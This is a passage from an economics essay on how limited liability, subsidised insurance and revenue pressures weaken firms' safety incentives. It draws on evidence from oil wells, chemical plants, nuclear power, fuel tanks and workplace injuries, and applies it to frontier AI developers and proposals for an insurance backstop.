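Each year runs from March to February. After allowing for oil and gas prices and the season, Boomhower attributes a rise of about five percentage points in the overall exit rate to the bond. Some small firms probably left earlier than they otherwise would have, which would help explain why so few left in 2003. But departures also fell among the largest firms that year, so conditions in the industry must have improved as well.

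The smallest four-fifths of firms cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded. Licence renewals in the three years before and after had no measurable effect on output. Many leases changed hands in the two months before the renewal date. Most of this production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The production that disappeared was expensive to extract, and Boomhower thinks its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit.

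Departing firms orphaned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month afterwards. The rate of rule violations fell by about 23%. According to the American Economic Association, small drillers accounted for the fall in violations of water protection rules, while large drillers' violations hardly changed. Some small drillers improved their practices, and those with the worst records left.

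The results for exits and output are the most reliable, because firms could not choose their renewal month. The environmental results compare all of Texas before and after the change, so something else at the time could have contributed. But a change in prices or general enforcement would probably have affected large firms too, and their violations barely changed.

The falls in orphan wells and violations are better evidence that the rule was beneficial than the exits are. An insurer has to charge for paperwork as well as risk, so some of the firms that left may have been careful ones that couldn't afford the bond. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that both kinds of rule can keep out people with few assets who ought to be allowed to operate.

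The bonds were also small. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that an operator with 100 or more wells has to provide $250,000, which is at most $2,500 a well. Plugging and cleaning up a typical abandoned well costs $20,000 to $40,000. In the 15 states that produce nearly all American oil and gas, the money set aside covers less than 2% of an estimated $151.3bn cleanup bill, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*. So although the Texas rule changed how small firms behaved, it left most of the cleanup cost uncovered.

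Large firms can still leave the cost to others by selling their old wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-value wells in California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania are especially likely to go to low-value firms. After the sale, the wells produce about as much as before, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. Some sales may happen because small buyers can run such wells more cheaply, but they still move the cleanup duty to firms less able to pay for it.

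### Parent companies after the Bestfoods ruling

A parent company generally isn't liable for its subsidiary's debts, so a company that puts a hazardous plant into a separate subsidiary usually risks only what the subsidiary owns. But the American Superfund law of 1980 lets the Environmental Protection Agency make the owners and operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up. The average cleanup of a site on the agency's priority list costs $43m.

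Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company counted as an operator. In seven of the eleven regions these courts cover, a parent could be liable if it controlled its subsidiary or had the power to. In the other four, plaintiffs had to show that the parent had abused the corporate form, for example by fraud. That year, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the plant itself, and that ordinary supervision, such as appointing directors and approving budgets, is not enough.

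The ruling reduced parents' exposure in the seven circuits and had much less effect in the other four. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, *Journal of Finance*, 2021) uses this difference to test how plants responded. It follows the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, comparing plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals but were in different circuits.

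In the seven circuits, toxic releases to the ground rose by 5% to 9% relative to plants elsewhere. Plants there also became at least 15% less likely to modify their equipment or processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the plants were taking less care without producing more. In Texas, by contrast, much of the improvement came from changes in who was drilling and how much. Akey and Appel suggest that output stayed the same because pollution controls are often a fixed cost, which does not depend on how much a plant makes.

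The increase in pollution came from subsidiaries with poor credit scores. Shavell's argument predicts this, since a solvent subsidiary pays for its own cleanup and whether its parent is liable makes no difference. Pollution did not increase at plants without a parent company, so a regional change unrelated to the ruling is a less likely cause.

The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. In nearly 85% of the records, a plant released none of the chemical to the ground. To include these zeros, Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms, which can make the result depend on the unit of measurement. They report similar results after adding 1,000 pounds instead. Even so, the 5% to 9% is not an estimate of the increase in total tonnage.

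Companies report their own releases, though they can be penalised for false reports. With only eleven circuits, the result could also be a coincidence, but it holds when any one circuit is left out and when the comparison covers only neighbouring states. The study does not show how many people the extra pollution harmed. It also does not show what companies would do with no liability at all, because subsidiaries still had to pay what they could and other rules on hazardous waste still applied.

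In 2008, the *Apex Oil* ruling made it harder for some companies to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy, which left less money for their lenders. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that the affected companies then polluted less and paid more to borrow. By contrast, pollution had risen when courts protected those with money at stake.

### Could AI developers pay?

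Trout asks whether frontier AI companies will be judgment-proof, but he stresses other problems when he summarises what pushes them towards too little care. These include the race for market share, overconfidence, the large upfront cost of safety research, and the damage one company's accident could do to the whole industry's reputation.

The cap on liability matters little for the largest developers unless the harm is extreme. Suppose an AI system caused $20bn of damage. A developer with $200bn in assets could pay in full, so the cap would not affect its decision and any lack of care would need another explanation. The same damage would bankrupt a developer with $5bn in assets, which would leave the other $15bn out of its decision.

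Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, though he states that it did not fund the research. He recommends requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, which would benefit his employer's industry. Compulsory insurance is the standard remedy for firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause, so the case for it is weaker if the developers can pay. Trout replies that insurers can also correct other distortions, but this depends on whether they can judge how safe a developer is.

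Some frontier developers belong to much larger companies, and whether victims could collect from the parent would depend on how it had organised the business. A company can deliberately lower the cap on its liability by moving risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. The *Bestfoods* evidence suggests that some would respond to that protection by taking less care, but it comes from factories, where precautions and dangers are easier to observe than in AI development.

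Suppose a start-up has $50m and is considering a release that would add $30m to its value but has a 5% chance of causing $1bn of harm. The expected harm is $50m, which exceeds the $30m gain, so the release is harmful on balance. But the start-up can lose only the $50m it has, so its own expected loss is $2.5m and it goes ahead. Akey and Appel found that pollution rose about three times as much at subsidiaries whose parents were closer to financial distress. A start-up running out of money may similarly choose a risky release over a safe decline.

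If the start-up built its product on a larger company's model, the victims might also sue the larger company. If a court found the model's maker partly responsible, the maker would have a reason to check who was using its model and for what, much as a parent company has a reason to supervise its subsidiary.

A company worth $1tn can also be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it causes. If its system had a 0.1% chance each year of causing $5tn of harm, the expected harm would be $5bn a year. The company could lose at most $1tn, so its own expected loss would be only $1bn a year. It would not spend $2bn a year to remove the danger, even though doing so would leave society $3bn a year better off.

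A company's market value can also overstate what victims could collect. Much of the $1tn may reflect future profits that investors would no longer expect after a catastrophe, so victims might recover only $200bn. The owners would still lose the whole $1tn, so the company can have more reason to be careful than its ability to pay suggests, unless its owners expect a government rescue.

Executives may have less to lose than the company's owners. Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution came from firms whose executives' pay rose most with the volatility of the share price. Share options have this effect because they gain value when the price rises but can't fall below zero. If executives at AI companies are paid in the same way, their own losses are capped regardless of how much the company owns.

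Damages cannot deter a company from causing human extinction, since nobody would be left to sue or to pay. The people making the decision would die too, which gives them some reason for care, but probably far too little. If each death is valued at the Environmental Protection Agency's $9.1m, a 0.1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of about $9,000 for an executive and about $73tn for the world's roughly eight billion people. Even an executive who valued their own life a hundred times more highly would put their loss at less than $1m, and the gain from a successful release might easily exceed that.

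Courts could make the company pay in advance by awarding extra damages for smaller accidents with the same cause. But if such accidents were 1,000 times as likely as extinction, the extra award for each would have to be about $73tn to cover the deaths extinction would cause. No company could pay that, so this remedy would fail for the same reason as ordinary liability. Rules that apply before release suit harms of this size better, if the regulator can identify the danger in time.

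### Liability caps in vendors' contracts

A company can also limit its liability by contract, even if it could afford to pay in full. Software vendors commonly cap what they owe a customer at the fees paid over a set period, often a year, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. If a customer pays $50,000 a year and the vendor's AI agent destroys records worth $5m, the customer might recover only $50,000.

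A liability cap can be a reasonable bargain. The customer chooses which systems the agent can reach and how closely to supervise it, and the vendor can charge less because it carries less risk. The cap is harder to justify where the harm comes from a flaw in the model that the customer had no way to detect, or where a small customer had to accept standard terms. Courts in many places refuse to enforce caps in some circumstances, such as deliberate wrongdoing.

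Like the "solely responsible" terms that Dickinson Wright describes, a cap does not bind injured outsiders. If the agent instead breaks into another company's systems and does $5m of damage, that company can sue the vendor for the full amount, provided it can show that the vendor is legally responsible.

Vendors can recover the money if the customer has promised to reimburse them for such claims. But a customer with $1m can reimburse at most $1m, so the vendor must pay the other $4m and still has a reason to be careful.

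The outsider is worse off where each defendant owes only its own share of the damages, as in some American states. If a court puts 80% of the blame on the customer, the vendor owes $1m and the customer owes $4m but can pay only $1m. The outsider collects $2m of its $5m, even though the vendor could have paid the full amount. Requiring customers to carry insurance for the agents they use, or making the vendor pay whatever the customer cannot, would close this gap.

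## Subsidised insurance: when others absorb part of the loss

Insurance can make an organisation face the cost of accidents it could not pay for on its own, as a bond requirement did for small Texas drillers in Boomhower's study. It can also make an organisation more careless if the premium does not depend on how the organisation behaves.

Moral hazard means taking less care, or more risk, because someone else bears part of the loss. A risk-based premium counters it by rising and falling with the customer's expected losses. Subsidised insurance weakens that link because it is priced below the expected loss. The subsidy may be underpriced government insurance, a legal limit on what a company owes, or a public promise to pay for losses above some amount. Even without a promise, a company that expects the government to rescue it after a disaster has cover it never paid for, which Trout calls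 charity hazard.

### How the price of cover changes behaviour

Suppose a fuel warehouse has a 2% chance each year of a fire that would do $10m of damage to its neighbours. The owner can afford to pay for the damage, and the courts would certainly make it pay. Sprinklers costing $50,000 a year would halve the chance of a fire, preventing $100,000 of expected damage a year.

| Cover | Premium without sprinklers | Premium with sprinklers | What sprinklers save the owner |
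|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Full cover at a flat price | $200,000 | $200,000 | nothing |
| Full cover at a risk-based price | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Flat price, but the owner pays the first $6m | $80,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Government cover at a flat, subsidised price | $50,000 | $50,000 | nothing |

The owner installs the sprinklers only if they save it more than $50,000. An insurer that can't see whether a customer has sprinklers can still encourage the customer to install them by setting a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. But a $6m deductible doesn't work on an owner who has only $1m and can't pay it.

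The government cover also keeps open warehouses that should close. An owner who earns $120,000 a year before insurance would shut down if cover cost $200,000. When it costs $50,000, the owner makes $70,000 a year and stays open, while society loses $80,000. An unsubsidised flat premium at least limits how much of a dangerous activity people do, as it did for the judgment-proof plant. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) makes the same point about cyber insurance, which insurers have often priced by a customer's size and industry.

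### Whether insurers make good regulators

Buying insurance can only worsen the level of care in an organisation that already takes the right amount. In Trout's framework, insurance can reduce harm only where something else, such as competition or too few assets, has already made the organisation careless, and where the insurer's efforts to reduce losses add more care than the cover takes away.

Insurers can do this by inspecting customers, refusing to cover the worst ones, and declining to pay if a customer broke the policy's terms. They may also have more to gain from safety than their customers do. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets only part of the benefit, because it also makes the neighbours' houses safer, but an insurer that covers the whole street gets most of it. For the same reason, insurers have paid for research that no single customer would fund, such as car crash tests.

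Trout's best example is workplace injury. In the 1910s, American states made employers liable for injuries to their workers, and insurers began to send inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also changed in that period, so insurers don't deserve all the credit for the improvement.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two American law professors, doubt that insurers usually regulate well. Trout cites them for cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. An insurer that underprices to gain market share subsidises the risk as a government might, but it will run out of money if it does so for long.

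Cyber insurance has become the main test case. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied its record in 2025, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, summarises their findings in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). They found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Insurers also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed more attacks.

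Trout concedes part of this. He describes insurers' lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with a hacked company, because the findings could have proved it was negligent. Withholding the findings lowers the insurer's bill but makes the next attack more likely to succeed. However, he notes that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan customers' systems continuously and now agree on some protections to require, such as a second proof of identity at login.

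Whether insurers improve safety seems to depend largely on whether they pay whenever harm occurs. An insurer that pays for every workplace injury can save money only if there are fewer injuries. If victims have to prove negligence, the insurer can also save money by making negligence harder to prove. Trout therefore wants developers to be liable for AI catastrophes without proof of fault.

### The Price-Anderson Act

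Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after private insurers had declined to cover commercial nuclear power at any price the utilities could pay. Lawmakers expected to need it for ten years, but Congress has kept renewing it, most recently until 2065.

Writing for the Cato Institute in 2002, the economist Anthony Heyes explained how the Price-Anderson Act then worked. Each nuclear operator had to buy $200m of liability insurance. If an accident did more damage than that, every operator in the country owed up to about $88m for each reactor it ran. With 103 reactors, victims could collect about $9.5bn in total without having to prove fault. Operators owed nothing for damage above that limit.

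A severe accident could do far more damage. Earth Track, which monitors energy subsidies, reports a 2019 estimate by the Japan Center for Economic Research that the Fukushima accident would cost $315bn to $728bn. The Japanese government's estimate was much lower.

The subsidy is the difference between what operators pay for limited cover and what full cover would cost. Nobody sells full cover, so economists have had to estimate its price.

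Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the subsidy from the premiums that insurers charged for the first $160m and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They fitted a curve giving the likelihood of every size of loss in between, and calculated the subsidy from the part of the curve above the liability limit. It came to $60m a year for each reactor before 1982, when the limit was $560m. Congress later raised the limit to about $7bn, which left less damage uncovered. Heyes gives their range as up to $33m a year in 2001 money, which must refer to the higher limit.

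Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit*, found that the study had misread the insurance contracts. Correcting the mistake reduced the estimate of the subsidy to between a tenth and a quarter of the original figure, or roughly $3m to $8m if applied to the $33m.

Another official estimate, in the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, puts the subsidy at about $600,000 a year for each reactor without using premiums. It takes the chance of a severe accident from a government study of a Virginia plant and the damage from a study of one near Philadelphia, and counts $5m for each death and $2.5m for each injury.

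Their published figures are inconsistent. They expected an accident causing about $500bn of damage three times in every 100 million years, which gives an expected cost of $15,000 a year, not $600,000. They did not explain the difference. They also warned against treating the result as precise, since they only wanted to see how much the Act affected the price of nuclear electricity.

If every accident above the limit caused $500bn of damage and operators paid $10bn of it, each estimate would imply a different frequency for such accidents.

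| Estimate | Yearly subsidy per reactor | Reactor-years between disasters | Years between disasters with 103 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, highest figure | $33m | 15,000 | 140 |
| The same, divided by ten | $3.3m | 150,000 | 1,400 |
| Congressional Budget Office | $0.6m | 820,000 | 7,900 |

A few decades without such an accident in the United States are consistent with all three rows, so experience cannot settle which is right.

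Heyes distrusts the first two estimates, one of which is his own. The method works only if someone at the insurance company knows the true odds and has priced the policy accordingly, and he writes that "no such person exists". He thinks the real subsidy could easily be ten times his estimate.

Trout has more faith in nuclear insurers. In the 1970s, they expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which was roughly right, while the latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000. The gap is a reason to doubt estimates that rely on official accident odds, such as the Congressional Budget Office's. But the insurers were right about incidents common enough to observe, and the subsidy depends on much rarer ones.

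The estimates are small compared with the cost of running a plant. According to the Congressional Budget Office, an extra $6m a year would raise the cost of nuclear electricity by 1%, so even the highest estimate would raise it by only 5% or 6%. Yet Dick Cheney, then the US vice president, said nobody would invest in nuclear plants without the Act. Both claims may be true, because investors may refuse to risk an uninsurable loss that would destroy the company, even if its average yearly cost is modest.

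### Did the Act make nuclear operators less careful?

Some defenders of the Act deny that it is a subsidy, because the government has never had to pay for damage above the limit. Heyes replies that if the government offered to pay for his car insurance, he would benefit whether or not he crashed.

A better defence of the Act is that, without it, an operator would buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt if the damage exceeded its assets, so victims might collect less than they would under the Act. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, an article on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes Rothwell's later conclusion that the Act has given the industry no direct subsidy.

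But a scheme can be better for victims and still weaken the operator's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose an uninsured operator with one reactor and $3bn of assets caused $100bn of damage. Without the Act, victims would collect at most $3bn and the operator would lose everything. Under the 2002 rules, victims would collect about $9.5bn, but the operator itself would owe them only $88m. Once the damage passed the limit, containing the accident would no longer reduce the operator's liability.

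Operators have other reasons to be careful. An accident would probably destroy the reactor, and Heyes expects that loss and the damage to the operator's reputation to be enormously expensive. Every other operator would also have to pay its share, so operators have a reason to watch each other. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also sets and enforces safety rules.

Heyes found little or no hard evidence on whether the limit has made operators less careful. His best evidence is from a Canadian court case in the 1990s over a similar limit, in which an expert witness described an internal memo from the utility Ontario Hydro. The witness thought it showed that the company had some discretion over safety even under regulation and looked for cheaper alternatives to extra safety spending. Trout reports that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold, and gives insurers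 part of the credit because they inspect plants and rate their safety.

The Act is therefore much better evidence that public cover can keep an activity going than that it makes people careless. The nuclear industry expanded even though private insurers would not cover accidents in full.

### Flood insurance and leaking fuel tanks

Nuclear plant operators are few and closely supervised, but public insurance has also covered millions of property owners whom nobody could supervise as closely.

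The US government has sold flood insurance since 1968, and for decades it charged many older buildings less than their risk justified. In 2017, Congress cancelled $16bn that the programme owed to the Treasury, which left taxpayers to absorb losses that premiums had not covered. Cheap insurance encourages people to live in flood zones, but a community must adopt building rules before its residents can buy it, which makes new houses there safer. The programme could therefore have put more people in danger even as it reduced the damage to each new house. In 2021, it began to price each property by its own risk, though the law limits how quickly most premiums can rise.

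Fuel tanks show more directly what happens when insurance prices start to follow risk. Many American states run funds that pay to clean up leaks from petrol stations' underground tanks. A flat fee usually finances these funds, so the owner of a rusting tank pays no more than the owner of a new one. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in the 1990s, and owners had to turn to private insurers, who charge more for old tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White compared Michigan with neighbouring states that kept their funds, and found that leaks became less frequent in Michigan. This is stronger evidence of moral hazard than the nuclear case, since the owners and tanks were similar and the main difference was who paid.

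### Insurers are withdrawing from AI

Insurers have been trying to avoid the risk from AI systems, which suggests that subsidised insurance is not the main reason developers release systems with documented risks. If it were, developers should have plenty of cheap cover.

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use, published two exclusions for generative AI, forms CG 40 47 and CG 40 48, for use from January 2026. An insurer can attach either one to a general liability policy, which normally covers injury and damage that a business causes to others. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion, PC 51380. According to CSIS, it bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover just because someone accused it of using AI.

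Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. Insurers file exclusions to get permission to use them, but they have not yet attached many to policies. AIG, one of the largest insurers to file, said it had no current plans to use its own.

Insurers' main objection is that they can't assess the risk, because they often don't know which models a customer uses or what it uses them for. They also fear that one flaw in a popular model could cause losses at thousands of customers at once. Insurance normally works because only a few customers have an accident in any year, and the premiums of the rest cover the losses.

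Specialist insurers do sell some cover for AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly public material. It found insurers that cover hallucinations, the false statements that models produce, or declines in a model's performance over time. But public descriptions can overstate what a contract covers, so the paper treats its count of covered risks as an upper limit. The specialist policies that CSIS describes pay at most $25m to $50m per customer.

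Frontier developers need much more insurance. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI lawsuits*, citing a *Financial Times* report, puts OpenAI's cover for new AI risks at about $300m. Both companies considered paying claims with investors' money, and Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5bn settlement. According to CSIS, both have also reportedly explored setting up a captive, an insurer that a firm owns and uses to insure itself. A captive that keeps all the risk doesn't create moral hazard, because the firm still pays for its own losses.

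Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole industry. The company also says it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities at all. The National Law Review and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* both quote the prospectus.

### Do developers rely on the state instead?

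Insurance can explain little of what these companies do. If an OpenAI system caused $20bn of damage and the company's full $300m of cover applied, insurers would pay 1.5% of the bill. OpenAI would have almost as much reason to prevent the accident as it would without insurance.

Moral hazard is more plausible among the businesses that use AI. Many of their insurance policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so they may cover its risks without charging for them. Insurers call this silent cover. CSIS cites a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and others, which estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such policies. A business with silent cover can use more agents without paying a higher premium.

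Insurance may turn out to be worth little, but a business that believes it is covered will act as if it is until a court rules otherwise. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against claims that its products were addictive.

If this free cover has encouraged businesses to use AI, they should become more cautious when exclusions remove it at renewal. CSIS expects adoption to slow. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored its study, which recommends Fathom's own scheme for checking AI systems. Abraham and another law professor, Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that these fears would prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market will grow as it did for cyber risk. The exclusions have not spread far enough to show who is right.

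A developer may instead go without insurance because it expects the government to rescue it. But developers would also go without insurance if they could absorb their losses, thought an accident unlikely, or knew they could never pay. A rescue differs from a bankruptcy in that the owners might keep some of their investment. If lenders expected a rescue, they should charge the developer less interest than its risks would justify, which researchers could in principle measure.

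The public record contains little direct evidence that developers expect others to absorb part of their losses. Anthropic's prospectus is slight evidence against this, because it says the company may face "potentially significant uninsured losses". However, lawyers who write a prospectus have good reason to list dangers but not to mention a rescue that the company only hopes for.

AI developers have some reason to hope that governments will help absorb their losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers $32.5bn, many insurers stopped covering terrorism or limited what they would pay. Trout says major building projects stalled because banks often lend only to borrowers with this cover. Congress then agreed to absorb part of future losses from terrorism. Britain had set up a similar scheme in 1993 after bombings in London.

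Those governments mainly protected people who might become victims of an attack. A scheme for AI developers would protect the companies whose products caused the damage, so it would do more to weaken their reason to be careful. The historical examples make it more plausible that governments would rescue the insurance market than that they would rescue a developer that had caused a disaster. They are too indirect to show that developers deploy because they expect help.

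### A public backstop for AI

Several groups want governments to promise in advance to pay for the largest losses, which insurers call a backstop. CSIS proposes one that resembles the Price-Anderson Act. The July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic helped to write, suggests possible amounts. Private cover would pay roughly the first $500m, an industry-funded pool would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would back both. The report warns that the American terrorism insurance scheme works as a subsidy in practice, and cites evidence that it has caused moral hazard.

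Suppose five developers join an insurance scheme, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of causing $100bn of damage. The developer responsible pays the first $500m, all five share the next $20bn equally, and the government covers the remaining $79.5bn without charging them for it.

| Developer's assets | Expected yearly bill without the scheme | Expected yearly bill with it |
|---|---|---|
| $200bn | $100m | $4.5m |
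| $1bn | $1m | $1m |

The table shows what each developer expects to pay for its own accidents. Without the scheme, the richer developer would have paid for all of the damage, so it gains more from it and loses most of its reason to prevent an accident. The poorer one could never have paid more than $1bn, and the scheme leaves its bill unchanged. A free backstop therefore weakens the incentive to prevent accidents most for the developers that can afford to pay.

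The government could avoid this by charging for its share. If it charged the richer developer the expected cost of $79.5m a year, and adjusted the charge as the risk changed, that developer would again pay nearly the full cost of its risk. A flat charge would cover the government's costs but, like the warehouse's flat premium, would give the developer little financial reason to take precautions.

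The price is hard to set. After decades of nuclear power, estimates of the expected loss above the limit still differ more than fiftyfold, and AI changes much faster. CSIS therefore proposes collecting data on AI incidents before creating a backstop. It says that if private insurers can cover the risk, the backstop would never pay out "and thus would cost nothing". But a free promise to pay is valuable to its holder even if nothing goes wrong, as with Heyes's car insurance.

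A backstop would also need a precise definition of the losses it covers. Nuclear reactors are few and in known locations, but a flawed AI model could cause thousands of small losses in different industries, and lawyers could argue for years about whether they amount to one disaster. Merck, a drug company, spent years in a dispute with its insurers over whether a 2017 cyberattack counted as an act of war, with about $1.4bn at stake.

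Trout would prefer the developers to insure each other through a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its customers own. Each member would pay according to its risk and how much it deployed, and would have a reason to watch the others because it would share their losses. If the industry refused, the government could make insurance compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has also called for compulsory insurance like that required of nuclear operators. But a catastrophe could cost more than a handful of developers own between them, so a mutual might be unable to cover it. The developers are also rivals, and would have to let an insurer they jointly own examine how they work.

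A subsidy can be justified. Heyes points out that limiting liability may make sense if it offsets another market failure, such as the difficulty of starting a new industry. That was the original argument for protecting nuclear power. The argument is weaker for the leading AI developers, which have had no trouble raising money. Most of the other market failures that Trout finds in the industry already lead developers to take too little care, and a backstop that reduced their share of the risk would make this worse.

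## Revenue incentives: what a pause would cost, and who would bear it

An organisation that expects to pay for all the harm it causes may still carry on if stopping would cost it more. The revenue incentive is the income it would lose by stopping, delaying or narrowing an activity. Even a monopolist has this incentive. If the only ferry to an island stops for a week of repairs, its owner loses that week's fares, although no competitor gains passengers.

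### Profit, pay and promises

In its simplest form, the incentive to keep deploying is the profit a firm would lose by pausing. A ferry owner who stops service for repairs saves fuel, so the lost profit is the fares minus the cost of that fuel.

A manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales may refuse a delay that would benefit the owners over ten years. Raising the damages a company must pay would hardly affect managers who leave before it pays, as most of DuPont's 1984 board did. To correct these incentives, the owners would have to change how they pay managers.

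Even a short pause can threaten an organisation that has financial commitments to meet. A ferry owner who borrowed to buy a boat and has a payment due on Friday could lose the boat after a week without fares. A cash reserve or a lender willing to wait would remove this problem without any change in the law.

### Money already spent and money already promised

Money an organisation has already spent should not affect whether it deploys a model, because it cannot get the money back either way. Suppose a developer has spent $10bn training a model that, if released, would earn $6bn after running costs but create $7bn of expected liability. The developer should not release it, and this would be just as true if training had cost $1bn. But the managers who approved the $10bn may prefer a risky release to admitting that they wasted the money.

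A company loses more from a pause if it must keep making payments it has already committed to, and this can change its decision. Suppose a service earns $100m a month and uses $70m of rented computers. If the company pays only for what it uses, a month's pause costs it $30m. If it has signed a contract to buy at least $70m a month, it owes that money anyway and the pause costs $100m. With the same $50m a month of expected liability from running the service, the company would pause in the first case and continue in the second.

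If the supplier can rent the idle computers to someone else, the contract does not make the pause more expensive for society, because another customer is using the computers the company is still paying for.

Debt adds the risk of bankruptcy. If the company in the example had $100m in cash, it could make one monthly debt payment without revenue but not two, so a two-month pause could bankrupt it even though the business is worth $2bn. Lenders should be willing to cover the gap, since the business is worth far more than the missing payment, but they may not believe that the pause is temporary.

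A company that needs new capital also has to consider how investors will react to a pause. If it plans to sell shares in six months, a drop in revenue could lower the price of every share it sells, even if the customers are sure to come back.

### What happens to safety when production is worth more

Studying mines is one way to separate the effect of the revenue incentive from that of a shortage of money. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses short-term changes in world metal prices to study American metal mines. When prices rise, stopping production to fix a hazard loses the mine more revenue, but the mine also has more money to spend on safety.

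Injury rates rose substantially when prices rose, and so did breaches of safety rules. Injuries fell when a mine's cash flow rose without any change in the value of its production. When prices rose, the higher value of continuing to produce therefore increased injuries by more than the extra cash reduced them.

This evidence isolates the revenue incentive unusually well, because a mine selling at a world price does not lose its customers to a rival when it stops. Price rises may also cause injuries in other ways, such as by leading mines to hire inexperienced workers or dig in more dangerous places, though inexperience is a less obvious reason for a company to break more rules.

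### Earnings targets and managers' pay

Share prices can fall sharply when a company misses analysts' earnings forecasts. eBay's shares dropped 22% after it missed one forecast by a single cent, according to Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). A manager slightly short of the target can cut spending that investors do not see, such as training or maintenance.

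Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, matched earnings to injury records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2011, using 35,350 yearly records from 868 firms. About one worker in 24 was injured each year at firms that met or just beat their earnings forecasts, compared with about one in 27 at other firms, according to OHS Insider. That is about 12% more injuries, or five more a year for every 1,000 workers.

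Injuries were higher at firms that just met their forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. A general slump or boom would not easily produce that pattern. The firms that just met forecasts also had heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, as the theory predicts. The link between just meeting forecasts and injuries was stronger where a firm's injury insurance premiums depended less on its injuries, which suggests that risk-based premiums can offset some of the pressure.

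The study does not prove that targets caused the injuries. A firm that happened to need a lot of overtime one year might both reach its target and have more injuries. Firms also report their own injuries, and one that adjusts its activities to please investors might underreport them, in which case the true gap would be larger.

Pay can have a similar effect. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak found in 2015 that companies whose chief executives received more stock options had more product safety problems, such as recalls, though the link was weaker for chief executives who had founded their companies. This fits Akey and Appel's finding that the extra pollution came from firms whose executives gained most from a volatile share price. But boards may grant more options at companies that launch many new products, which would have more recalls anyway.

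### When firms are short of money

Debt and lost income also make workplaces more dangerous. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rise with a firm's debts and after a sudden loss of cash, and fall after an unexpected gain. An earlier draft, *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2013), compared each workplace with itself over time, which rules out the explanation that firms in dangerous industries borrow more. Cash shocks had a stronger effect at firms with more debt.

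Wardlaw told The Safety Mag that firms short of cash pay their lenders first and neglect spending whose benefits are distant or hard to value. This may cost them more than it saves, since firms with more injuries were worth substantially less. However, a failing firm could have both more injuries and a lower value for other reasons.

Lenders can add to the pressure directly. Many loans include covenants, which are promises to keep debts or profits within certain limits, and a lender can intervene when a borrower breaks one. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety worsened after such interventions and attributes this to cost cutting. A firm that breaks a covenant is usually in financial trouble already, so some of the injuries might have happened without the lender's intervention.

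Debt does not always have this effect. Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw found that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought companies, even though these purchases usually add a lot of debt. They suggest that the new owners removed the pressure to meet stock market investors' quarterly expectations. If so, owners' patience can matter more than the amount of debt.

### What Anthropic has earned and promised

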